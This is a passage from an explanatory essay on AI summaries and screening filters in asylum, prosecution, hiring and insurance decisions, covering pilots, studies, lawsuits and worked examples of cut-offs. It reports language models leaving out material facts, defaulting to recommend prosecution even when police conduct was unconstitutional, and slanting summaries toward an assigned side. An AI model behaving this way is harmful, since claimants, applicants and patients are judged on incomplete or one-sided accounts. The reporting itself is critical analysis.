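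Their remedies would need to be used carefully in asylum cases. One makes the model less likely to choose words with negative associations, which could tone down a true account of torture. Another summarises each third of a document separately and gives each about a third of the final length. This helps keep facts near the end in the summary, but a long opening about the claimant's journey would get as much space as the arrest.

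Changes like these matter only if they affect decisions. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others read about one who mocked the tribunal. These details were legally irrelevant and appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, but the judges ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o nearly the same task and found that how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed did not affect its decisions.

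A summary that dropped such details could therefore change a judge's vote even if it stated the law perfectly. The evidence is limited because the experiment included only 31 judges and varied facts about the defendant, not the wording of a summary. It also doesn't settle whether a good summary would include these details, which depends on whether judges should only apply rules or also respond to the person before them.

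### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses two AI tools in asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers officials' questions using the department's notes on conditions in each country. Both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group, a British digital rights organisation, based the report on a six-month investigation and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools.

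The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports a 2024 test of ACS in two decision-making units. In the first eight-week phase, 60 officials received summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, also eight weeks, the numbers were 45 and 15. Across both phases, the officials logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. The department chose the two units because they were available, and the officials reported their own times.

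Technical specialists read every summary before an official used it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or missing information. When the department later reviewed a sample of decisions, about the same share from each group met its standard. This result is reassuring about checked summaries, but in live use officials receive most summaries unchecked.

The decisions made without ACS were also a low standard for comparison. Tuckett (2026), the official who inspects the asylum system, calculated in *An inspection of asylum casework* that 54% of decisions reached the Home Office's target standard in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's own figure was 62%, and its target was 75%. If decisions were equally good with and without ACS, many in both groups may still have been poor.

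The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out these references to make the pilot technically simpler, and some officials said the summaries saved them little time as a result. An official who doubts a sentence has to search up to 50 pages for its source. References would help less with omissions, because nothing in a summary points to a passage it left out. A tool could address this by marking the parts of the transcript that no sentence in the summary draws on.

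Some of the most quoted results come from a survey after the first phase, which only 26 officials answered. Of these, 65% wanted to keep using the tool, 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in them. Open Rights Group has cited the 23% figure, as did the then minister for asylum in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). The second survey received six replies, which the department excluded.

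The search tool, APS, had a separate pilot in which 50 officials used it for 270 cases and 30 officials worked without it on 214. The users saved an average of 37 minutes per case and reported that 82% of their queries produced enough information and references. Officials have to open the full country note before relying on an answer. The notes already condense other reports about a country, so an APS answer is a summary of a summary. An official who opens the full note can check whether the answer represents it fairly, but not whether the note left out something from the original reports.

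### What the later checks counted as a failure

The department gave APS to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. On 20 April 2026, Norris told Parliament that ACS was not yet in operational use. In another answer, Norris confirmed that it was in use a week later.

Most of what outsiders know about the live tool comes from replies to freedom of information requests. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes replies showing that Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries since the rollout. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. Any summary that fails or that a specialist flags is supposed to get a second review. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30.

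Open Rights Group compared these results with the 9% removed in the pilot, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The campaigners gave failure rates of 22% at the first review and 15% at the second (30 of all 203 summaries). The 15% figure is fairer because those summaries failed after a second look. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%, which would still be higher than the pilot's 9%.

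The same campaigners estimate that the specialists checked 0.3% of summaries. They assume ACS produced about 70,000 summaries in four months, based on the number of cases the department handles. The Home Office hasn't disclosed the actual number, and if many of those cases did not involve a new summary, the specialists checked a larger share.

The failure rate also depends on the marking rules. Specialists score each summary on five criteria. The Home Office said in a September 2026 reply that a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, which measures whether it agrees factually with the interview. Illingworth points out that a summary cannot fail solely because of a poor score for relevance, which covers whether it left out the most important facts.

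Under these rules, the first summary of the teacher's interview could pass. Each sentence matches the transcript, and an official would learn that the claim concerns two detentions, which might count as useful. A strict specialist could still fail it, so some summaries with serious omissions will fail, depending on what each specialist considers useful. In the pilot, missing information was explicitly a reason to remove a summary. The live rules look more lenient on omissions, yet a larger share of summaries failed under them than in the pilot.

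The department could defend the rules by arguing that ACS is only meant to help officials find their way around a case. If an official then reads the whole transcript, a fact missing from the summary does little harm, whereas a false statement could cause confusion. This defence works only if officials read the whole transcript.

Other checks are unlikely to catch omissions. The department's regular quality check covers whether an official considered all the documents in a claim, but not the quality of the summary. Officials can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The department had stopped its specialist testing of APS by August 2026.

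The Home Office has also refused to publish the ACS prompt. Illingworth reconstructed one, answered the interview questions as if claiming asylum, and ran the prompt a hundred times to see how the summary of that single interview varied. The results may differ under the department's own prompt.

### The ministers' position and the lawyers' opinion

Ministers say the tools do not decide claims. Norris told Parliament that officials cannot use ACS to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. A Home Office spokesperson gave WIRED a similar account in October 2026 and said the department would publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

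Illingworth objects that officials would otherwise have spent the 23 minutes saved reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This goes a little too far, because people read faster when they already know the outline of a case, and officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Some may have read every page in less time. But the pilot relied on officials' own reports, so we can't rule out that others skipped pages. Anyone who reads only the summary can't tell what it left out.

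Officials also have reasons to hurry. In the inspectorate's survey, 84% of decision-makers believed that senior managers put quantity before quality, and in July 2025 the department raised its productivity targets. Time pressure also affects the transcript. Inspectors found interviews in which officials had asked applicants to keep their answers short and had not properly explored important facts. A summary cannot recover details that applicants had no chance to give. Many officials felt that the standard two hours was too little, although the Home Office responded that a newer format allows at least two and a half.

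The legal case against the tools comes from barristers commissioned by Open Rights Group, who work at Cloisters Chambers and Doughty Street Chambers, according to The Independent's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*. Their argument in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (March 2026) starts from the rule that an official must consider all material facts when deciding whether someone has a well-founded fear of persecution. Both tools write new text instead of only organising the original, so they can leave out material facts. An official who relies on that text and neglects the original may fail to consider relevant evidence, which can make the decision unlawful.

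The barristers also argue that any assessment of quality should measure whether the tools picked out the material facts. In the checks on live summaries, the closest criterion is relevance, but a summary cannot fail on relevance alone. The barristers think it is likely to be unlawful to use a summary without telling claimants about it and giving them a chance to correct it. The Home Office confirmed in August 2026 that it does not specifically tell claimants about the use of AI.

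This is advice to a campaigning organisation, not a court ruling, and its main argument depends on officials relying on summaries instead of the record. The barristers found no clear guidance telling officials to read all the source material, but Norris told Parliament the following month that officials must do so. In June, Open Rights Group's briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions* made the narrower criticism that officials do not have to check the AI's text against the original. Norris's statement and the briefing's criticism can both be true, since an official could read the full transcript without comparing it with the summary.

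The benefits are uncertain as well. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial asylum decisions after April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Saving 23 minutes per transcript has therefore not visibly sped up the system as a whole, though these figures don't show that ACS slowed it down, because staffing and priorities also affect them. The borders inspectorate has asked the campaigners for more information while it chooses its topics for next year, but has not confirmed an inquiry.

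### Memos that favour prosecution

Legal memos often recommend an outcome, which ACS is not supposed to do. Companies now sell prosecutors tools that draft memos and charges. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) tested what a general-purpose model recommends when it turns a police report into a memo.

The researchers used 20 real police reports on shoplifting, drug possession and possession with intent to distribute. They wrote a second version of each with a clear legal flaw, such as unconstitutional conduct by the police, and varied the names and races of the people arrested. GPT-3.5-Turbo then wrote more than 140,000 memos using four prompts, which asked it to act as either a prosecutor or defence counsel and gave it either a little or a lot of context.

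Pulvino and colleagues found that the model consistently recommended prosecution over dismissal or diversion (sending someone to a programme instead of to court). It did so even when the prompt took the defence's perspective, when there was little evidence, and when the police had clearly violated the Constitution. The researchers call this a "prosecutorial default bias". They had expected to find racial bias, but did not find stark differences by race.

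Someone who tested the model only for racial bias could therefore have concluded that it was fair. The default also affects who sets policy. Most chief prosecutors in the United States are elected, and voters may choose one who promises to send first-time shoplifters to a diversion programme. If the office's software keeps drafting memos that favour prosecution, junior staff will have to argue against the draft every time they apply that policy.

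The model's reliance on a police report may explain part of the result. Such a report is one side's account, written by the officers who made the arrest, and a defence lawyer would normally look for other evidence before accepting it. The model had only the report, so giving it a different role in the prompt changed its task but added no facts. The lack of other evidence can't explain why the model recommended prosecution even when the report itself described a constitutional violation.

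With so many memos, chance variation in the model's answers is not a serious worry, but all the memos are based on only 20 reports. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also long out of date. Pulvino and colleagues predict that newer models will have leanings of their own, and that a model better at picking up details might show less of this default and more bias based on names. The experiment also measured only what the model wrote, so it can't show whether a prosecutor who read the memos would charge more people.

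### Summaries written for one side

In the prosecution study, telling the model to act for the defence did not remove its preference for prosecution, but in a different task, the role in the prompt did change what a summary contained. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models summarise 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law. Each model summarised each judgment four times, making 1,600 summaries in all. One prompt asked for a summary without giving a role, and the others asked the model to write as a judge or as a lawyer for one of the sides.

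The prompts contained different instructions as well as different job titles. The judge's prompt required impartiality, and the prosecutor's required attention to facts for and against the accused, as Swiss law does. The defence lawyer's prompt called for arguments that supported the client, facts to back them up, and answers to likely counterarguments.

Cho and colleagues measured selection by listing the facts in each judgment, having a model label them as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party, and checking which ones each summary included. Their measure of favourability is a subtraction:

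bias = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

If a summary includes eight of ten facts that help the defendant and five of ten that hurt, its score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A summary that includes five of each scores 0, as does one that includes none, so the researchers also report the overall share of facts included.

In one study, AI summaries written for a client's lawyer included a narrower selection of facts than those written for neutral roles. Summaries also tended to favour the assigned role even when the models were prompted to be balanced. The pattern was less consistent for the court's legal reasoning, where it varied by model and case.

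In an early test, OpenAI's o1 wrote summaries in different legal roles. Another model scored each from 0 (no bias) to 10 by looking for legal points that o1 had left out but an expert had included in a summary on a Swiss law blog. The judge's summaries averaged 6.48. The prosecutor's scored 0.15 points higher, the defence lawyer's 0.48 higher, and those for the two sides in private cases 0.50 and 0.57 higher. The differences between roles are statistically clear but small compared with the judge's score. Even when told to be impartial, o1 left out much of what the expert had included.

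Longer summaries were not more complete. In criminal cases, o1's summaries averaged 670 words for the defence lawyer and 380 for the judge, yet the defence summaries scored worse for omissions. The defence prompt had asked for rebuttals, which take up space.

A defence lawyer can reasonably use a summary that favours the defence, because arguing for the client is the lawyer's job and the other side has a lawyer too. The danger is that someone else will read the summary and assume it is neutral. Cho and colleagues also worry that models will infer a user's role from earlier conversations and adjust summaries without being asked. A prosecutor might then request a neutral summary and receive one that favours the prosecution. Their experiment did not test this, because the prompts stated every role explicitly.

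An asylum official usually has only one AI summary, with no competing version from the claimant's side. Giving the official two summaries, one written to support the claim and one to test it, would at least show where they disagree. It would also use up some of the time the summary was meant to save.

### What judges use, and what clerks already did

Judges are also tempted to read a shorter version of the evidence. Posner and Saran note that some already use general-purpose models, and Illingworth reports that the courts service in England and Wales has listed a summarising tool on the government's public register of algorithms. The judiciary's guidance there accepts summarising as a suitable use of AI if the judge makes sure the summary is accurate. A judge could follow this guidance carefully and still miss an omission, because a summary can leave out evidence even when everything it states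 is accurate.

Courts relied on summaries long before language models. The US Supreme Court receives around 4,000 petitions a year and agrees to hear a small fraction of them. Since 1972, most of the justices have shared the work of screening petitions through the "cert pool". Each petition goes to one law clerk, usually a recent law graduate, who reads it and writes a single memo for all the justices in the pool. The memo sets out the facts, the lower court's ruling and each side's arguments, and normally recommends whether to take the case.

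The pool has some of the weaknesses of an AI summary. If the clerk overlooks the best argument in a petition, several justices may miss it too. Critics, including Justice John Paul Stevens, have argued that clerks tend to recommend refusing petitions because an unwise grant is embarrassing, while an unwise refusal rarely attracts attention. That is a default towards one outcome, as in the prosecution memos, though it comes from clerks' concern for their reputations rather than a model's training. Like asylum claimants, the parties cannot see the summary of their case or correct it, because the memo stays confidential unless a justice's papers later become public.

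But the pool has advantages over ACS. Each memo has a named author whom a justice can question, and many clerks write memos, so the writer's leanings vary from case to case. A justice's own clerks can also check the petition and add comments to the memo. The stakes differ too, because refusing a petition leaves a lower court's decision standing, while an asylum official makes the first decision on the claim.

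Stevens stayed out of the pool for decades, Samuel Alito left it in 2008, and Neil Gorsuch chose not to join when he came to the Court in 2017. Clerks for a justice outside the pool review petitions without relying on the shared memo. It takes four votes to hear a case, so a justice who spots a neglected petition still has to persuade three others, but the Court at least has a second reading of the full record. The Home Office could add a similar check by having some officials decide a random share of claims without ACS and comparing the facts they relied on with those in the summaries.

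## Filters and cut-offs in company decisions

Companies use filters to choose which job applicants a recruiter sees and which insurance claims a doctor refuses. A reader who doubts a summary can go back to the original, as some justices' clerks do with petitions, but a filter gives the reviewer little reason to open the file.

Surveys give different figures for how common AI is in hiring. A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), refers to surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI tools to hire. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a figure of about one in four organisations from an association of personnel managers. The surveys probably differ in what they count as AI.

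### From a target to a ranked list

The designers of a filter start with a target, the thing they want to predict. The software gives each item a score that should rise with the chance of meeting the target. It then removes items below the cut-off and shows the rest in a ranked list.

Suppose a firm wants to find good warehouse supervisors. Its records have no column for "good", so the designers have to pick something the firm has recorded or can measure.

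| Target | Who tends to score well | Who tends to score badly |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles people the firm hired before | People with the usual background | Suitable people whom past recruiters overlooked |
| Stays at least two years | People with few other options | People likely to leave because of illness or children |
| Can start quickly | People who are out of work | People who must give three months' notice |
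| Accepts low pay | Younger applicants | Experienced applicants |
| Wording matches the advert | People who rewrite their CV for each job | People who did the same work under another title |

A manager could give a business reason for choosing any of these targets. Past hires are the most tempting because a large firm has thousands of examples, but they reflect recruiters' choices, including any prejudice, and don't show how the rejected applicants would have performed.

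A well-known case from health care shows how much the choice of target can matter. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that picked patients for extra help with complex conditions. Its target was the future cost of a patient's care, which sounds close to need. But the US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients picked from 17.7% to 46.5%. Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved this, because the disparity came from using cost to measure need.

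The score also has to put different qualities on one scale. A designer or a training process determines how many years of experience make up for a missing certificate, and how much a two-year gap in employment counts against someone. A gap may help predict who will leave early, but it is also common among people who have been ill.

Even a ranked list with no formal cut-off has one in practice, because recruiters stop reading at some point. Ranks also don't show how close candidates' scores are, since a fraction of a point may separate ranks 100 and 101. If a firm always takes the top 100, the same CV with the same score can pass when few people apply and fail when many do.

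### One thousand applicants

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for ten posts, and 100 of them would do the job well. The filter passes 100 people, 60 of whom would do the job well.

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Unsuitable | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A recruiter reads the 100 files and correctly identifies the 60 suitable people. She fills the ten posts from among them, and everyone she hires does well. She never learns about the 40 suitable people whom the filter removed. In the terms used for the consultation tools, precision and recall are both 60%, but she can calculate only the precision from the files she has.

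The firm may not mind, because it needed ten good people and got them. The 40 suitable applicants who were screened out have more reason to mind, especially if they have something in common. If the score marks people down for gaps in employment, more of the suitable applicants with gaps will be among the 40 than among the 60 who passed, and one of them may be the best applicant.

Suppose the score runs from 0 to 100 and the firm had set the cut-off at 70. Other cut-offs would have given these results:

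| Cut-off | Passed | Suitable, passed | Unsuitable, passed | Suitable, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 68 |
| 70 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 20 |
| 50 | 350 | 92 | 258 | 8 |

With this score, lowering the cut-off lets through more suitable people but also more unsuitable ones. Lowering it from 70 to 60 adds 20 suitable people and 80 unsuitable ones. Lowering it again to 50 adds only 12 more suitable people and another 138 unsuitable ones.

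### Deriving the cut-off from the costs

The firm can work out the best cut-off if it first puts a price on each error. Let *A* be the cost of passing an unsuitable applicant and *R* the cost of rejecting a suitable one. For an applicant whose chance of being suitable is *p*, passing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting has an expected cost of *pR*. Passing is cheaper when

*pR* > (1 − *p*)*A*, which is the same as *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

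Suppose each unsuitable applicant who passes costs the firm $100 in staff time, and the firm values the loss of a suitable applicant at $150. It should then pass anyone whose chance of being suitable is above 100/250, or 40%. Of the 60 applicants who scored in the 70s, 28 (47%) are suitable, so the firm should pass that group. Of the 100 who scored in the 60s, 20 (20%) are suitable, so it should reject that group. The best of these cut-offs is therefore 70.

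If the loss of a suitable applicant counts as $900, the bar falls to 10%. People in the 60s now pass, while those in the 50s, of whom 8% are suitable, still don't. Adding up both kinds of error gives the same answers:

| Cut-off | Total cost if *R* is $150 | Total cost if *R* is $900 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $11,000 | $62,000 |
| 70 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 60 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 50 | $27,000 | $33,000 |

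Whether *R* should be $150 or $900 depends largely on whose losses count, which the arithmetic doesn't determine. With 60 suitable people for ten posts, the firm loses little when it misses one more. But the person it misses may lose months of wages, and $900 may understate that loss.

Few firms are likely to write these numbers down, but a cut-off implies a range for them. Among the four options here, 70 is the best only if missing a suitable applicant is between about 1.1 and 4 times as bad as passing an unsuitable one. A manager who chose 70 because it produced a convenient 100 files has accepted a ratio in that range, probably without thinking about it.

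### Why the log of accepted applicants can't help

Firms tend to check a filter by looking at how the people it passed turned out. In the example, 60 of the 100 people who passed were suitable. The firm would see the same result whether the 900 rejected applicants included no suitable people or 400. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the firm finds out whether someone is suitable only if it lets that person through.

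The firm can also draw the wrong conclusion from the log. At a cut-off of 80, 32 of the 40 people who pass (80%) are suitable. A manager who compares this with the looser filter's 60% will conclude that the stricter filter is better, although it misses 68 suitable people instead of 40. The team revising the prompt at Veterans Affairs made the opposite error, because it looked only at contracts the prompt had failed to flag.

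Retraining the model on the firm's own hires makes a penalty for employment breaks harder to correct. If the filter rejects nearly everyone with a break, the new data include almost nobody whose work could show that the penalty is wrong. To find out, the firm would have to let through a random selection of the applicants the filter rejects.

Rejected applicants can't easily supply the missing evidence because they don't see their scores or the other files. Many don't know that an employer used AI, which experts consider one reason there are few lawsuits, according to Claims Journal.

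### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main exception is a lawsuit against Workday, whose personnel software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through the platform and being hired for none. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours. The plaintiffs now allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which would mean the AI learns to match past hiring. Workday disputes this.

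The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job advert and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It can also report that it could not score an applicant. Employers can turn the tool on or off. A recruiter can use any of the three boundaries between the labels as a cut-off for which applications to read, and whoever set those boundaries decided which applicants fall on each side.

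Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead, finding it plausible that employers had delegated part of their hiring to the software. She rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. The remaining legal theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally.

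In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim against Workday as a group. Workday had argued that nobody belonged in such a group because it doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out. Lin disagreed, citing its skills ratings and its website, which advertised "job recommendations". She also held that the applicants had enough in common even though employers gave the ratings different weight, because the alleged harm was having to compete "on unequal footing", which would have happened before any recruiter made a choice.

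Two rulings in 2026 mostly favored the plaintiffs. In March, Judge Lin decided that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

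Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its tools examine only qualifications and are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That answers an accusation of deliberate discrimination better than one of disparate impact, because a tool that doesn't use age can still give older applicants lower scores, for instance by rewarding recently fashionable skills.

Workday's other defences are harder to dismiss. On 10 November 2026 it opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of much larger classes, which it says could cover millions of people. It also asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer configures them, and that employers decide whom to reject. It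 says that for most people in the age group, there is no evidence that any of the features ever scored them.

Workday also points out that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This would be strong evidence for Workday if similar people had applied for similar jobs at both groups of employers. But job applicants usually hear nothing back, with or without AI. A Workday witness put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers, or about 13 applications per offer.

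Those totals also weaken any inference from Mobley's own record. If every application had the same independent chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get none, which would be a lot of people with so many applicants. To show a disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare scores across age groups. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contain no ages.

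Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software disadvantaged anyone.

### Testing screeners with matched CVs

Researchers can test a screener without access to a company's records. They write two equivalent CVs, put a name common among white Americans on one and a name common among Black Americans on the other, and compare the responses.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this method on 14 language models released over three years, with 24,024 paired postings for each. The bias reversed direction across generations of models. Models that favoured white-sounding names also tended to favour male-sounding ones. An employer who tested a tool last year therefore can't assume the result still holds after the vendor switches to a newer model, or even that any remaining bias favours the same group.

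Instructions about the cut-off can also affect which candidates an AI tool favours. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to hiring prompts, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

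These audits compare groups, so they can't show whether a screener picks suitable people. The filter in the worked example could treat both names in every pair the same and still reject 40 suitable applicants. Because the audits change only the name, they also leave out other differences between groups, such as gaps in employment.

### The employers' case for filters

Employers can answer that recruiters working alone do badly on the same test. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Distinctively Black names lowered the chance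 of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied a good deal between companies, which is also a kind of inconsistency.

Some employers in the later experiment may have used software, so its results may not reflect purely human screening. Still, the two experiments give good reason to doubt that removing the filter would make hiring fair. Officials argue that consultation tools make decisions more consistent, and the same argument applies to hiring. An auditor can also run thousands of matched pairs through software far more easily than anyone can run a field experiment.

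The same consistency becomes a problem when many employers share a filter. Suppose ten employers each independently screen out 40% of suitable applicants. A suitable person who applies to all ten has about a one in 10,000 chance of being rejected by every one. If all ten use the same filter with the same settings for similar jobs, that chance is 40%. Workday says that customers configure its features themselves. Different settings would reduce the risk, but how much depends on how many customers change them.

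### Cigna's automatic matching of codes

In hiring, the reviewer normally sees the applicants who passed the filter. The US health insurer Cigna built a process in which doctors instead review the claims that fail.

Cigna's PxDx process (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis codes that the company's policy accepts for it. If they match, the software can approve the claim without a doctor. If they don't, the claim goes to a Cigna medical director, who can sign a denial on the grounds that the service was not medically necessary. Cigna adopted the system more than a decade before ProPublica investigated it in 2023, so it did not depend on a language model.

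According to that investigation, as reported in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 at a time.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side set out its position, the company said PxDx speeds up payment for covered services. It also said its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information sent with the claim, and will overturn a denial if an appeal shows that the service was necessary. The patients suing Cigna say the doctors rubber-stamped what the algorithm had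 decided.

The dispute is partly about what "medically necessary" means. If it means that the codes fit the policy, a doctor may not need long to confirm a mismatch, though 1.2 seconds is very short even for that. If it means that the patient needed the test, the doctor would have to open the patient's file. A necessary test can also fail the match because the clinic entered the wrong diagnosis code, much as a blank record counted against the ceiling-lift contract at Veterans Affairs.

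If PxDx wrongly approves a claim, Cigna or the employer funding the plan pays for the test, but if it wrongly denies one, the patient may get the bill. An appeal can reveal a wrongful denial, but a log of appeals leaves out patients who paid without appealing.

At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for the benefits themselves. He let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the patients file their request to represent a class by 29 October and that Cigna reply by 11 January 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

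### UnitedHealth's forecasts of care

In 2023, the families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth over its forecasting tool, nH Predict. Both members had Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme for older Americans. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool to deny care after hospital stays and overrode physicians' decisions.

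Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, says nobody uses nH Predict to decide coverage. It describes the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need in a facility and later at home, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. It says coverage depends on the federal criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

The same software can be used in both ways. Suppose a tool forecasts that half of the patients like this one will be ready to leave a nursing home within 17 days. A family can use that number to plan, and no harm follows if the patient needs 25. But if staff end cover on day 17, half of these patients will lose it too early, even though the forecast was correct. This can happen even if nobody sets a cut-off in the software. To find out which use was normal at UnitedHealth, the court will need records of how often staff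 approved care beyond the forecast and what happened to the staff who did.

The court let the plaintiffs continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its insurance, but found that federal law ruled out several other claims, according to midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce some or all of the documents the plaintiffs had requested in six of seven categories. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for evidence and for the plaintiffs' request to represent a class.

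## Why review at the end can leave an upstream choice in place

Workday says employers decide whom to reject, and Cigna says its medical directors look at the claims they deny. Ministers say officials, not software, decide asylum claims. Each answer relies on a person at the end to correct earlier mistakes. That person may lack the information to do so, as the councillor does when nothing on her page mentions disabled access. A reviewer who has the information may still defer to the tool, and one who distrusts the tool may lack the time or authority to act.

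A remedy for one of these problems often has no effect on the others. Training may make a recruiter trust the tool less, but she still can't see the 900 applications that the filter removed.

### Two records that produce the same page

In the bus-lane example, the tool dropped disabled access as a topic because it counted only 140 comments about it. The full record is *x*, as before. Suppose a second record, *x*′, is identical except that those 140 comments are about the colour of the road surface. The tool would drop that topic too and print the same page, so *T*(*x*) = *T*(*x*′).

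Let *d* be the councillor's way of deciding, which turns any page she reads into a vote. Because she reads only the page, and the two pages are identical,

*d*(*T*(*x*)) = *d*(*T*(*x*′))

Suppose that, after reading everything, she would have delayed the scheme in the first case and approved it in the second. Then one of her two votes is wrong by her own standards. More skill or effort would give her a different *d*, but the equation holds for every *d*.

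Knowing about the 5% cut-off doesn't help her tell the two pages apart, because it makes her equally suspicious of both. Suppose she learns that one in five schemes with a page like this has a serious problem the page doesn't show. If she always approves, she will be wrong 20% of the time, and if she always delays, 80%. Delaying every scheme may still be sensible if missing a harm is much worse than losing a month, but she can't tell which schemes need the delay.

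Some different records must get the same short summary, because there are far more possible sets of 5,000 comments than possible pages of 400 words. This does no harm if those records call for the same decision, which depends on what the reviewer cares about. A councillor who thinks a consultation should only measure majority opinion would vote the same way on *x* and *x*′, and so would lose nothing if both had the same summary.

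The argument also applies only to reviewers who rely on the page alone. A councillor who uses a wheelchair may ask about access regardless of what is on the page, and a councillor who opens the spreadsheet can find the 140 comments.

### An honest investigation that doubles the convictions

Knowing exactly how a tool works and allowing for it may do little to protect a reviewer, as an example from economics shows. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the judge knows the design and the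 law requires him to report the full outcome.

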